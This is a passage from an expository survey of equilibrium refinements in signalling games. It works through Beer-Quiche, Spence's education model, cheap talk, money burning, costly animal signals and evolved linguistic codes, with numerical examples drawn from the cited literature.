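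Battigalli and Siniscalchi stated this assumption precisely in terms of how people revise their beliefs. A player *strongly believes* something if he keeps believing it as long as nothing he has seen contradicts it. Suppose the receiver strongly believes two things together, that the sender is rational and that the sender expects the equilibrium in which both types order quiche and the receiver does not duel. If the sender then orders beer, the receiver can keep both beliefs only by concluding that the sender is surly. A rational wimp who expected to eat quiche without a duel would not order beer, but a rational surly sender might if he thought a duel after beer was unlikely enough. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that assumptions of this kind characterise the intuitive criterion.

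A sceptic could reject the assumption that the receiver, on seeing an unexpected order, still believes the sender shared his view of the equilibrium. Rationality alone does not require this belief, and the unexpected order is some evidence against it. If both types were expected to order quiche, for example, a receiver who sees beer could decide that this sender never expected quiche to be safe. The beer drinker might then be a rational wimp who feared that ordering quiche would lead to a fight.

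### What the two types expect

Sobel and colleagues found that the result depends on whether surly senders and wimps must expect the same reaction from the receiver. They use rationalizability, which repeatedly deletes any strategy that is not a best response to some belief about the remaining strategies, and apply it to the smaller game with the sure payoff. If the surly sender and the wimp are treated as separate players, each with his own guess about the receiver, the outcomes that survive are exactly those that pass the iterated intuitive criterion, which repeats the original test after each round of deletions. If they are instead treated as one player who learns his type later, he has a single guess, and the procedure deletes more.

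The second of the small-preference games shows why it matters whether the two types can hold different guesses about the receiver's response. Both types like beer, the surly sender by 0.02 and the wimp by 0.01, and a duel costs 2. If their guesses can differ, a wimp may expect no duel after beer while a surly sender expects one for certain. Only wimps would then switch to beer, so the receiver can believe that a beer drinker is a wimp, and the quiche outcome stands. If their guesses must agree, a surly sender would take any risk of a duel that a wimp would take. Wimps then make up at most a tenth of the beer drinkers, so the receiver does not duel, and the quiche outcome fails. Requiring the guesses to agree comes close to what Banks and Sobel's divinity requires.

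*The Epistemic Spirit of Divinity* (Battigalli and Catonini, 2022) explicitly assumes that both players expect the same outcome. When the receiver sees an unexpected message, he supposes, if he can, that the sender is rational, that her beliefs about his behaviour fit the expected outcome, and that those beliefs do not depend on her type. The sender believes that he interprets messages this way, he believes that she believes it, and so on.

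If a sender's expectations do not depend on his type, the case against the quiche outcome in the original game no longer has to assume that senders are sure of their payoff from quiche. A wimp drinks beer only if he thinks a duel is at least 50 percentage points more likely after quiche than after beer. A surly sender with the same expectations would also drink beer, because he prefers it. So whatever senders expect, wimps are no more common among beer drinkers than in the population. The receiver therefore has no reason to duel a beer drinker, and surly senders switch to beer.

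Stiglitz's objection does not defeat this version of the argument, which also avoids the troubling result in Spence's model. An employer who reasons this way about 0.015 units of education concludes only that the worker is able with probability at least 0.99. He can still pay 1.99, so the able worker gains nothing from the education, and the pool at 1.99 holds. Rejecting the pool requires the stronger conclusion that the worker has zero probability of being less able, and Stiglitz's objection undermines that step.

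Eső and Schummer (2008) point out in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* that types may also differ in how well they reason. If clever types are more likely to work out what an unexpected message implies, the receiver should take that into account, but it is unclear how. They avoid the problem by asking which groups of types could credibly claim a message. A group's claim is credible if everyone in it would gain whatever probabilities the receiver assigned to its members, and nobody outside it could be sure of gaining. An equilibrium is vulnerable if, for some unused message, exactly one group has a credible claim.

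In one example, an employee may take an MBA. Half of employees are quantitative and half are not, and each gets a payoff of 2 without an MBA. If an employee takes the MBA, the employer can make him chief financial officer, move him to human resources, or keep him in his job with a raise. The table gives the employee's payoffs.

| Employee | No MBA | MBA, finance chief | MBA, human resources | MBA, same job with a raise |
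|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Not quantitative | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In one equilibrium nobody takes an MBA, because the employer would assume that anyone who did was not quantitative and move them to human resources. The intuitive criterion does not rule out this equilibrium, since employees of either type could hope for a raise. D1 and strategic stability do not rule it out either. But if the employer took an MBA as a sign that an employee is quantitative, only quantitative employees would gain from taking one, and no other group could credibly use it to identify itself. Eső and Schummer therefore count the equilibrium as vulnerable.

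The same test agrees with the intuitive criterion in Beer-Quiche. In the quiche outcome, only surly senders can credibly identify themselves by drinking beer. In the beer outcome, a wimp who ate quiche and admitted to being a wimp would have to fight, and a wimp who ate quiche and claimed to be surly would not be believed, because no surly sender would want to switch to quiche. The MBA case shows that the intuitive criterion can be too cautious as well as too strong, because its first step keeps any type that would gain under the most favourable response.

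### Comparing whole equilibria

Stiglitz's objection suggests that the receiver should not change his belief about one message while holding the others fixed. If surly senders leave quiche for beer, the meaning of both breakfasts changes, and the consistent way to describe the result is as another equilibrium. Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-Based Refinements in Signalling Games*, built a refinement on this idea. It compares two equilibria in three steps:

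1. Take a message that nobody sends in the first equilibrium but some types send in the second.
2. Check whether all the types that send it in the second equilibrium are at least as well off there as in the first, with at least one better off.
3. If so, the receiver should read the message as an attempt to move to the second equilibrium and believe that it comes from those types, in proportion to their numbers. If the first equilibrium depends on a different belief, the second defeats it.

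An equilibrium is *undefeated* if no other equilibrium defeats it. In Spence's model with 1% of workers less able, pooling at a tiny amount of education defeats separation. Nobody chooses that amount in the separating equilibrium, and pooling there gives both types nearly 1.99, which they prefer to the 1.5 or 1 they get by separating. Pooling without education can't defeat separation itself, because it would have to do so at a level of education that separation leaves unused, and the less able already choose no education there. Pooling without education is still undefeated.

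The undefeated refinement does not rule out either outcome in Beer-Quiche. Both types drink beer in one outcome and eat quiche in the other, but only the surly sender is better off in the beer outcome and only the wimp in the quiche outcome, so neither outcome defeats the other. Of the four kinds of refinement that Zeng compares, this is the only one that keeps both outcomes. It did better than the intuitive criterion in at least one experiment, on firms and outside investors, reported in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014).

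Zeng's own refinement, persuasiveness, lets a type follow others into an equilibrium that it likes less. It compares one equilibrium with a second in which some types send a particular message. Types that prefer the second equilibrium move to it first. The remaining types that send the message there then decide one at a time. A type moves too if staying behind would leave it no better off than moving, even with the receiver's most favourable response, once the receiver knows that the others have left. If every type that sends the message in the second equilibrium ends up moving, and at least one gains, the second equilibrium is more persuasive than the first.

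Wimps prefer the quiche outcome, but they follow surly senders from quiche to beer. Once the surly senders have left, a wimp who stays with quiche has to fight and gets 1, against 2 in the beer outcome. Surly senders don't follow wimps from beer to quiche. If the wimps left, the remaining beer drinkers would all be surly and would keep their 3. The beer outcome is therefore more persuasive than the quiche outcome.

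Zeng's three-type version of the education model illustrates the effect of the extra step. Abilities are 1, 2 and 3, with shares of 35%, 20% and 45%, and everyone earns 2.1 if nobody studies. In another equilibrium, the two abler types take just enough education to keep the least able from copying them. The ablest get 2.13, the middle type 1.85 and the least able 1. The middle type would rather stay in the pool, but it pays only 1.36 once the ablest leave, so the middle type follows them. Persuasiveness selects this second equilibrium, although both equilibria are undefeated. Compared with the pool, the ablest gain about 0.03, while the middle type loses 0.25 and the least able lose 1.1. Whether this selection is acceptable depends on how far one thinks the ablest type should decide for the rest.

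In education models of this kind, Zeng proves that the most persuasive equilibrium is the one the ablest type likes best, with ties broken by the preference of the next-ablest type. With two types, this equilibrium is pooling when at most half of workers are less able and separating otherwise. In 1997 the economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson studied how play evolves in the same two-type game. Zeng reports that their process can always settle on the most persuasive equilibrium but sometimes cannot settle on the separating one.

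These refinements treat small message preferences differently. The next table applies the refinements to the two pooling outcomes in the four small-preference games, with a stake of 2 and nine surly senders for every wimp.

| Surly sender's preference for beer | Wimp's preference for beer | Intuitive criterion | Undefeated | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | Beer | Beer and quiche | Beer |
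| 0.02 | 0.01 | Beer and quiche | Beer | Beer |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Beer and quiche | Beer | Beer |
| −0.01 | −0.02 | Beer and quiche | Quiche | Quiche |

The intuitive criterion selects between the beer and quiche outcomes only when the two types have opposite tastes, whereas the undefeated refinement does so only when they have the same taste. If both types prefer beer, both are better off when everyone drinks it, so the beer outcome defeats the quiche outcome however slight their preferences and whichever type likes beer more. Under persuasiveness, only the surly sender's taste matters, because wimps will choose the same breakfast as him to avoid being recognised.

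Persuasiveness does not always rank equilibria clearly. In some games two equilibria are each more persuasive than the other, and in others the comparisons form a cycle. Zeng gives an example in which the sender and receiver both want to coordinate but a single message could mean either of two things. A third equilibrium, in which nobody sends that message, then looks safer, although it is the least persuasive of the three.

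### Agnostic beliefs

Milchtaich instead tries to avoid choosing a belief by requiring responses to be best under every consistent belief, a standard he calls agnostic sequential equilibrium. Neither pooling outcome of Beer-Quiche meets it. No pooling equilibrium in Spence's model does either, because the wage employers would pay for an unused level of education depends on which type of worker they believe chose it.

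Adding the intuitive criterion's restriction on beliefs restores the beer outcome. The receiver must then believe that a sender who eats quiche is a wimp, so his best response is to duel. The quiche outcome remains excluded, since the receiver must believe that a sender who drinks beer is surly and would not duel him. The restriction removes an outcome for ordinary sequential equilibrium and adds one here, but beer is selected in both cases. Milchtaich considers this agreement rather special, because it depends on the restriction leaving exactly one belief after the unused breakfast.

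The agnostic standard can also reject an equilibrium that is better for both types when their preferences between messages are small. Suppose again that both types like beer, the surly sender by 0.01 and the wimp by 0.02. The semi-separating equilibrium uses both breakfasts, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary belief and meets the standard. The equilibrium in which both types choose beer does not meet it, although both are better off there and neither would switch to quiche however the receiver responded.

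Milchtaich deals with such cases by allowing solutions that leave some responses unspecified. A solution can then specify that everyone drinks beer and that the receiver does not duel beer drinkers, without specifying his response to quiche. This is enough when both types prefer beer, but not in the original game, where a wimp who thought the receiver might not duel quiche eaters would want to eat quiche. The beer outcome there still depends on the receiver's belief that a quiche eater is a wimp.

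## Free and nearly free messages under conflicting interests

If neither type cares what he has for breakfast, Beer-Quiche becomes a game of cheap talk. The sender gets 2 if the receiver leaves him alone and 0 if there is a duel, whichever breakfast he chooses. Breakfast then matters to him only through the receiver's response, and surly and wimpish senders both want to avoid a duel.

When breakfasts are free, a sender's choice of breakfast cannot get him a better response than the receiver would give without seeing it. If the receiver duelled less often after beer than after quiche, every sender would drink beer, so beer would reveal nothing and the receiver would respond as if he had not seen the breakfast. If some senders choose beer and others quiche, the risk of a duel must be the same after both. With nine surly senders for every wimp, the receiver therefore duels nobody, and with three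 wimps for every surly sender he duels everybody. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the general rule that if all types rank the receiver's responses alike, and none is indifferent, a cheap-talk equilibrium brings about only one response.

Breakfast can still be informative without affecting what the receiver does. Suppose there are 9,000 surly senders and 1,000 wimps, and that all the wimps and 1,000 of the surly senders eat quiche while the rest drink beer. Half of the quiche eaters are wimps, so the receiver is indifferent between fighting them and leaving them alone. If the receiver leaves both groups alone, no sender has a reason to switch.

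Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives a hiring example with the same structure. A firm wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding one if it is low. Sally's payoff is 2 in the demanding job, whatever her ability, and at most 1 in the other. She would claim high ability in either case, so the firm learns nothing from the claim, and she can inform it only through a costly signal.

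### The jump at zero

In the costless game, neither the intuitive criterion nor D1 rejects either pooling outcome. When both types eat quiche, both get 2. A wimp who switched to beer and avoided a duel would also get 2, so beer is not equilibrium-dominated for him and the intuitive criterion cannot rule him out as the deviator. D1 rules out a type only if another type would strictly gain from deviating, and neither type can get more than 2.

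Refinements of this kind rule out no equilibrium outcome in any cheap-talk game. Kreps and Sobel point out that the receiver can always read an unused message as he reads a used one, and then no type gains by sending it. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, give another argument. In any equilibrium with unused messages, the senders of one used message can instead randomise between it and all the unused ones. The receiver's beliefs and responses stay the same, but every message is now used, so the refinements have no unused messages to apply to. In Beer-Quiche with free messages, every sender could toss a coin between beer and quiche. One in ten beer drinkers and one in ten quiche eaters would then be wimps, and the receiver would duel neither group.

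The coin toss requires exact indifference. If surly senders prefer beer by a millionth of a point and wimps prefer quiche by the same amount, the intuitive criterion rejects the quiche outcome, just as it does in the original game. Under exact indifference, the receiver need not threaten beer drinkers to sustain that outcome, but even this small preference makes the threat necessary again, along with the odd belief about who drinks beer.

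The outcome that survives when the preferences are close to zero depends on their signs. If the signs were reversed, the criterion would reject the beer outcome instead. Both outcomes are equilibria of the costless game, so a modeller who rounds a small preference down to zero loses the information needed to select between them.

However, the jump affects only what people eat, because the difference in payoffs between the two outcomes shrinks to zero as the breakfast preferences do. When wimps are in the majority there is no jump, because the semi-separating equilibrium converges smoothly to an equilibrium of the costless game.

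### Literal meaning in place of cost

Cho and Kreps imagined a surly sender explaining his beer in a speech, which persuades because a wimp would not want the beer. The economist Joseph Farrell asked what the speech could achieve alone. Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, assumes that the players share a language, so that the receiver understands an unexpected message and needs only to decide whether to believe it. He calls such a message a neologism. As Lai and Lim set out the definition, the claim "my type is in the group *K*" is credible, relative to a given equilibrium, if two conditions hold:

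1. Every type in *K* would do strictly better than in the equilibrium if the receiver believed the claim.
2. Every type outside *K* would do at least as well by keeping to the equilibrium.

An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

A sender in costless Beer-Quiche can make three claims: "I am surly", "I am a wimp" and "I am one or the other". When most senders are surly, everyone already avoids the duel, so no claim can make anyone better off. When most are wimps, the receiver duels everyone. The claim "I am surly" has a clear meaning, but a wimp would gain 2 from being believed, just as a surly sender would, which violates the second condition. The other two claims lead to a duel anyway. Every equilibrium of the costless game is therefore neologism-proof, whichever type is in the majority.

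Farrell's test has more effect when the types want different responses. In two games that Lai and Lim designed, the receiver has a safe response that suits him when he does not know the sender's type. In the first game, both types get 30 from the safe response and 20 if they reveal themselves, so the claim "I am one or the other" is credible and upsets the fully revealing equilibrium. In the second, one type gets 50 from the safe response and the other only 10, so the claim is not credible. In their experiment, subjects played the fully revealing equilibrium more often in the second game, where it is neologism-proof.

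The test can also reject every equilibrium. The standard model of partly conflicting interests comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982). Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Her employer wants to set the demands of her job equal to her ability, and Sally wants them to be 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual demands and the demands they want. The game has two equilibrium outcomes. In one, the employer ignores Sally and sets 0.5. In the other, Sally says "low" if her ability is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the employer sets 0.15 or 0.65. At an ability of 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she is indifferent.

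Neither outcome is neologism-proof. In the second, Sally could say "my ability is above 0.63". If the employer believed her, he would set about 0.82, which she would prefer to 0.65 exactly when her claim was true. In the other outcome, where the employer ignores her and sets 0.5, the claim "above 0.53" works the same way. Farrell acknowledged that some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium.

Matthew Rabin proposed a more lenient test of credibility in 1990, which Kreps and Sobel summarise. A claim is credible if being believed would give everyone it describes their best possible payoff, and if the receiver would respond the same way after allowing for others who might also make it. Equilibria that respect such claims exist in every finite cheap-talk game. "I am surly" passes the test when nine senders in ten are surly, because the receiver would still refrain from fighting if every wimp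 said it too. It fails when most senders are wimps, which is when a surly sender needs the claim to avoid a fight.

### A cost that every type pays equally

Charging every sender the same small price for a message does not help the refinements select an equilibrium in Beer-Quiche. Suppose that breakfast has no taste, but anyone who drinks beer pays a tax of 0.01. Everyone may eat quiche, or everyone may drink beer and pay the tax because the receiver would take a quiche eater for a wimp and duel him. D1 accepts this belief, since a wimp would accept exactly the same risk of a duel as a surly sender to save 0.01.

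Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005) adds a cost of this kind to Crawford and Sobel's model. Besides sending a free message, the sender can publicly destroy some of his own payoff, up to a cap, and destroying a given amount reduces every type's payoff equally. Kartik proves that as the cap shrinks to zero, every equilibrium comes close to one of the cheap-talk equilibria.

If the amount of money Sally can burn has a small cap, only the least able Sallys could reveal their ability exactly. Suppose a Sally with ability 0.5 could prove it by burning money, so that the employer set 0.5. A Sally with ability 0.4 wants exactly 0.5 and in equilibrium would get at most 0.45, so copying the abler Sally would save her a loss of at least 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. If the cap is below 0.0025, burning money cannot deter her. The same argument applies to every ability above 0.1.

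D1 does little to narrow down these equilibria unless the conflict is strong. If the cap is small and the least able Sally wants demands below the 0.5 that an uninformed employer would set, every cheap-talk outcome with no money burned survives D1. But if Sally wanted demands 0.6 above her ability, even the least able would want more than 0.5, and the most able would be the keenest to raise them. Under D1, the employer would then attribute any burned money to the most able, who would burn a little, so the equilibrium in which nobody burns anything fails.

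To select among the cheap-talk outcomes, Kartik uses a stronger condition, monotonic D1, which also requires that abler senders burn at least as much as less able ones and that the receiver never think less of a sender for burning more. Under a regularity condition on preferences, the equilibria that satisfy monotonic D1 approach only the most informative cheap-talk outcome as the cap shrinks to zero, because the least able sender can always identify herself by burning nothing. In Sally's case, the least able sender wants 0.1. If the employer ignored all messages, she would get 0.5, so she would rather reveal herself and get 0. In the two-message outcome she gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so she has no reason to reveal herself.

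Here the selection comes from the types' different preferences and the restriction on beliefs, while the cost only gives the receiver a way to rank messages. Kartik warns that the restriction is strong, because abler senders have no particular preference for burning money. In his companion model, where lying is costly and each type's least costly report is the truth, monotonicity alone narrows down the cheap-talk outcomes. He can therefore assume less about beliefs when the least costly message differs between types.

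### A cost that differs between types

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, study messages between groups that distrust each other. An older member of one group meets a younger member of another, and both choose peace or conflict. A bad group always fights, while a normal one prefers peace if it trusts the other side enough. The older player remembers an earlier meeting as reassuring or alarming, and this memory may be mistaken. Free messages convey no information, because every sender, including a bad one, gains when the other side is more likely to choose peace.

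They then make a dovish message slightly costly. It costs least for a normal sender with a reassuring memory, more for a normal sender with an alarming one, and at least that much for a bad sender. They find that, because the costs differ, only normal senders with reassuring memories send the message, however small the costs are. The receiver responds peacefully with a probability equal to the alarmed sender's cost divided by that sender's expected gain from a peaceful response, so the message works less often when this cost is smaller. If the cost is 0.01 and the expected gain is 0.25, the receiver responds peacefully 4% of the time.

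However, the stated equilibrium has a gap. A sender who expects peace only 4% of the time does better by fighting. The receiver should foresee this and, by the paper's first lemma, never choose peace. Beer-Quiche avoids this problem because the sender makes no further move after breakfast. Its semi-separating equilibrium relies on the same mechanism, with the wimp's dislike of beer replacing the alarmed sender's cost.

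### A cost measured from a private starting point

In both of these models, the influence of a message fades as its cost shrinks. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, finds the opposite when each sender has his own cheapest report, called an anchor, which the receiver cannot see. An analyst's anchor, for example, is the figure from his own valuation model, and publishing a different figure is costly. At zero cost the game is cheap talk. But if the anchor tends to rise with the true state, the receiver does better at any positive cost than by ignoring the report, and by at least a fixed amount however small the cost. The result covers equilibria in which the receiver's action rises smoothly with the report.

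A case with normal distributions shows how this works. Let the state have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the anchor equal the state plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The receiver wants his action to match the state, and the sender wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each loses half the squared distance from the ideal, and a report costs the sender *c*/2 times its squared distance from the anchor. Bertomeu's formulas give these figures:

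| Cost parameter *c* | Average inflation of the report | Uncertainty that remains for the receiver | Sender's expected reporting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 28% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 99.9 | 0.0001% | 4.99 |

As the cost of inflation falls, senders inflate their reports more, and the receiver subtracts the average inflation. The remainder depends less and less on the noise in the anchor, because senders in higher states want higher actions and can now raise their reports further to get them. The report becomes almost fully revealing, but the sender's total reporting cost rises as the cost of each step falls. At *c* = 0.001, that cost alone is about ten times the 0.505 he would lose if the receiver ignored him and he had no reporting cost.

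If the state has a lowest and a highest value, the total cost approaches a finite limit above zero. Bertomeu's proof that reports approach full revelation also assumes, rather than derives, that in equilibrium the receiver's response stays close to the full-information response as the cost falls.

The equilibrium without communication disappears because of where the cost is located. If the receiver ignored reports, each sender would report his anchor, which is informative, so the receiver should not ignore them. The same reasoning applies to Beer-Quiche with a majority of wimps, where surly senders drink beer even when the receiver pays no attention. If the anchor is pure noise, an equilibrium without communication always exists, but Bertomeu shows that informative equilibria also exist at some positive cost level. These depend on senders distorting their reports by different amounts. Near-full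 revelation also requires that senders can exaggerate without limit. With only beer and quiche to choose from, a sender who dislikes beer by a millionth can never incur a message cost above a millionth.

### Costs that fall only on deviators

As with the paper wasps, a signal that costs little to send can stay honest because cheating is costly. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, show that the cost can fall entirely on cheats, even when signaller and receiver have conflicting interests. In their simplest model, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost, but any higher claim is lethal. Every animal therefore advertises its true quality, at no cost.

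The cost need not be so drastic. Suppose an animal gains one point for each extra unit of quality that others attribute to it, and loses two points for each unit of exaggeration. Exaggerating then always loses more than it gains, and honest animals again bear no cost. Lachmann and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth cost functions. The marginal cost of claiming more must equal the marginal benefit at the animal's true quality, but the cost can stay close to zero until just below that point and then rise steeply, so the total cost to an honest animal can be as small as one likes.

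Whether nature provides such cost functions depends on the signal. If begging exposes hungry and well-fed chicks to the same risk from predators, honest begging is costly. A peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality before she mates, so the peacock's tail has to be costly to grow. Sparrows can test a rival's fighting ability by approaching or attacking him, and they punish birds whose dark throat patches exaggerate it, so the patches can cost little. Where other animals impose steep penalties, though, a bird that misreads an honest patch may start a costly fight.

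The surly sender in the beer outcome resembles these honest animals, since he gives up nothing to send the message that helps him. The wimp also drinks beer, but he gives up 1 in equilibrium to avoid losing 2 in a duel. His cost of drinking beer would have to exceed 2 for only deviators to bear it, as in the separating outcome.

The intuitive criterion requires much less of the same cost. No wimp drinks beer in the quiche outcome, but the criterion still rejects that outcome because drinking beer would be costly for a wimp, however small the cost.

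## Small message costs when sender and receiver want the same thing

Surly senders and wimps both want to avoid a duel, so the receiver can use a message to tell them apart only if it costs the wimp something. If the sender and receiver always want the same response, nobody has a reason to lie, and even free messages can convey everything the sender knows. But any message could stand for any fact. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described communication as a coordination problem in which signals have no meaning until people settle on one. A small difference in cost between two messages might help them settle on a meaning.

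### Two codes for two states

Suppose the sender has two possible types, which writers on common interests usually call states. The common state has probability 0.8 and the rare one has probability 0.2. The sender sees the state and either stays silent, which is free, or sends a message that costs her 0.1. The receiver then chooses between two actions, one suited to each state. Both players get 1 if the action suits the state and 0 if it does not.

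This game has four equilibrium outcomes. In the efficient code, the sender uses the costly message only in the rare state. In the reverse code, she uses it only in the common state. In the third outcome, she stays silent in both states, and the fourth is semi-separating.

| Outcome | Sender's payoff, common state | Sender's payoff, rare state | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
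| Efficient code | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Reverse code | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Always silent | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Semi-separating | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

In the semi-separating equilibrium, the sender is always silent in the rare state and sends the costly message three quarters of the time in the common state. Silence is then equally likely to come from either state, and nine times in ten the receiver responds to it with the action that suits the common state.

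When the sender is always silent, the receiver chooses the common action and is right 80% of the time. This is an equilibrium as long as the receiver would respond to the costly message with the rare action at most 10% of the time. The intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium. In the common state the sender already gets 1 and would get at most 0.9 by sending the message, so the message is equilibrium-dominated in that state. In the rare state she gets 0 and could get 0.9 by sending it. The receiver must therefore infer the rare state from the message. The sender then sends it only in the rare state, which is the efficient code.

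Any cost between 0 and 1 has this effect. At 0 the game is cheap talk, where the criterion rejects no pooling outcome. The gain from a tiny cost is much larger here than in Beer-Quiche, where the two pooling outcomes become almost equally good as the message preferences shrink. With a cost of 0.001, the sender's average payoff is 0.9998 in the efficient code, 0.9992 in the reverse code and 0.8 when the sender stays silent.

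However, the belief that supports the silent equilibrium is less odd than the one that supports the quiche outcome. If senders sent the costly message by accident equally often in both states, four in five accidental messages would come from the common state, and the receiver would be right to ignore them. Accidents upset the silent equilibrium only if they are more than four times as frequent in the rare state. The case against the silent equilibrium therefore depends heavily on treating the message as deliberate.

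The criterion does not rule out the reverse code. Both messages are in use, so Bayes' rule determines what each one means, and a sender who stayed silent in the common state to save 0.1 would get the wrong action. Adding a third message that costs 0.05 would let the criterion apply, but it would lead only to a less costly version of the same code, in which the sender uses the new message in the common state and stays silent in the rare one.

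The sender's types also disagree about which code is better, because each prefers the one that lets her stay silent. The sender is better off by 0.1 with the reverse code in the rare state and with the efficient code in the common state. The efficient code is better for her by 0.06 on average only because the common state occurs more often. The receiver gets 1 with either code.

### Starting from silence

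De Jaegher and van Rooij (2011), in *Game-theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests*, see this as a basic difference between common and conflicting interests. When interests conflict, the sender in an inefficient separating equilibrium wastes money on an expensive signal when a slightly cheaper one would be just as credible. When interests coincide, people would have to reverse the meanings of both messages at once to leave the inefficient code, and De Jaegher and van Rooij know of no argument that would get them to do it.

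They therefore ask which code could develop among people who do not yet communicate. They argue that an explanation of how communication begins has to start from pooling. This rules out any code that the intuitive criterion does not lead to from pooling, even if the code would be stable once established.

Their example is a driver who can flash her headlights to tell an oncoming driver whether there is a speed check ahead. Flashing takes a little effort, and speed checks are rare. If the oncoming driver normally drives fast, only a driver who has seen a speed check has anything to gain by flashing, so a flash comes to mean "speed check", which is the efficient code.

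The prediction changes if fines are so heavy that an uninformed driver slows down. Suppose slowing down for a speed check is worth 5 to both drivers, while driving fast on a clear road is still worth 1. With no information, slowing down brings 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average and driving fast brings 0.8. A driver who has seen a speed check then has no reason to flash, because the other car is already going slowly. Only a driver who has seen a clear road could gain by flashing, so under the intuitive criterion the receiver reads a flash as "clear road". Drivers therefore flash whenever the road is clear, which is 80% of the time. The average payoff is 1.72, compared with 1.78 for the efficient code and 1 for silence.

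An evolutionary argument supports the same conclusion. Receivers lose nothing by changing how they would react to a signal that nobody sends, so their reactions can drift until the signal is worth sending. But their reaction to silence is already settled, so only a code that keeps this reaction can evolve from a state where everyone is silent. If people drive slowly when they receive no signal, the reverse code evolves.

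The conflict arises because the code with the lower average message cost depends only on how often each state occurs, while what the receiver does when uninformed also depends on how much a mistake matters in each state. The conflict disappears if signals are free but sometimes get lost. Suppose the other driver misses one flash in ten. Flashing for speed checks then loses 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.1 on average, and flashing for clear roads loses 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08, so it is better to flash for clear roads. That is also the code that develops from silence. De Jaegher and van Rooij prove that, in their two-state model of lost messages, the better code is always the one that develops from silence.

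De Jaegher and van Rooij also cite a 2008 laboratory experiment on costly signals, by De Jaegher and two colleagues, which tested the case where the theory predicts the reverse code. The subjects played the efficient code anyway. De Jaegher and van Rooij suggest that its efficiency made it a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out so clearly that everyone expects everyone else to choose it. Neither the intuitive criterion nor their drift argument takes focal points into account.

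### Short expressions for common meanings

Linguists call the efficient code a Horn strategy, after Laurence Horn, who described a "division of pragmatic labour" in language. Ordinary expressions tend to have ordinary meanings, and longer or stranger ones tend to have unusual meanings. "Kill" suggests a knife or a pistol, while "cause to die" suggests something less direct, though either could describe both kinds of killing. The linguist George Zipf had proposed in 1949 that languages keep the average effort of speakers and hearers low.

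In *Signalling games select Horn strategies*, Van Rooy (spelt Van Rooij on later work) compares two explanations of the pattern. Speakers and hearers might work out the most economical reading afresh in each conversation, or they might follow a convention that evolved because it saves effort. Van Rooy finds the second explanation more natural.

One difficulty for the first explanation is that the speaker must know a lot about the hearer. Van Rooij and Sevenster, in *Different faces of Risky Speech*, consider a speaker who can use an explicit expression, worth 1, or a shorter ambiguous one, worth 1 + ε if the hearer understands it as intended and 0 otherwise. If she thinks he will understand with probability *n*, the shorter expression is better only when *n*(1 + ε) is above 1. To save 0.1, she must be at least 91% sure of being understood, and to save 0.001 she must be 99.9% sure. Small savings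 are therefore worth having only if both sides know very well which meaning is likelier.

Van Rooij (2008), in *Games and Quantity implicatures*, derives Horn's rule from the intuitive criterion, starting from a pooling equilibrium. His two-state game with one costly message has only two equilibria, silence and the efficient code. The reverse code is absent because he assumes that a receiver who hears nothing chooses the action for the more likely state. This assumption is reasonable if people begin in silence and mistakes are equally serious in both states, but it is already half of the code that the argument is meant to explain.

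Evolutionary stability doesn't rule out the reverse code either. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any small group that behaves differently does worse. Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, works through almost the same example, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and a message cost of 0.1. The efficient code has an expected payoff of 0.975 and the reverse code 0.925, but both are evolutionarily stable. The reverse code is stable because someone who used the efficient code among its users would nearly always be misunderstood.

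Silence gives a payoff of 0.75 and is only neutrally stable. It persists as long as fewer than 10% of receivers would respond to the unused message with the rare action. At 10%, a newcomer who sends the message in the rare state does as well as everyone else on average, and better when she meets another newcomer. This threshold is the cost of the message divided by the value of being understood, so a lower cost makes silence easier to leave. At a cost of 0.001, the threshold is one receiver in a thousand.

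Natural selection doesn't push receivers towards that threshold, because nobody sends the message. Jäger shows that under the replicator dynamic, populations from a positive share of starting points reach outcomes like silence and stay there. Selection combined with random drift can always reach a stable code eventually, but this may take arbitrarily long in a large population. He suggests the history of German as a possible example. Proto-Germanic merged two long vowels into a long *o* and had no long *a* until sound changes brought one back, probably several centuries later, so the language may have left a useful sound unused all that time.

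A code can be stable without covering the most common states. In another of Jäger's examples, three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are only two signals. One evolutionarily stable code identifies the first and third states and never the second. Receivers using it are right 70% of the time, but another code would raise this to 80%.

### Honesty as a tie-breaker

People who share a language do not have to invent a code. Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, starts from such a language and an iterative procedure that he interprets as the sender's reasoning. The procedure yields at least one "language equilibrium" in every sender-receiver game and sharp predictions when the players' interests coincide. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning and Games*, instead assume that players slightly dislike misusing the language.

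Their players have no hidden type, and what each one knows privately is what he is about to do. Two players send each other messages at the same time and then choose actions at the same time. Their main example comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann:

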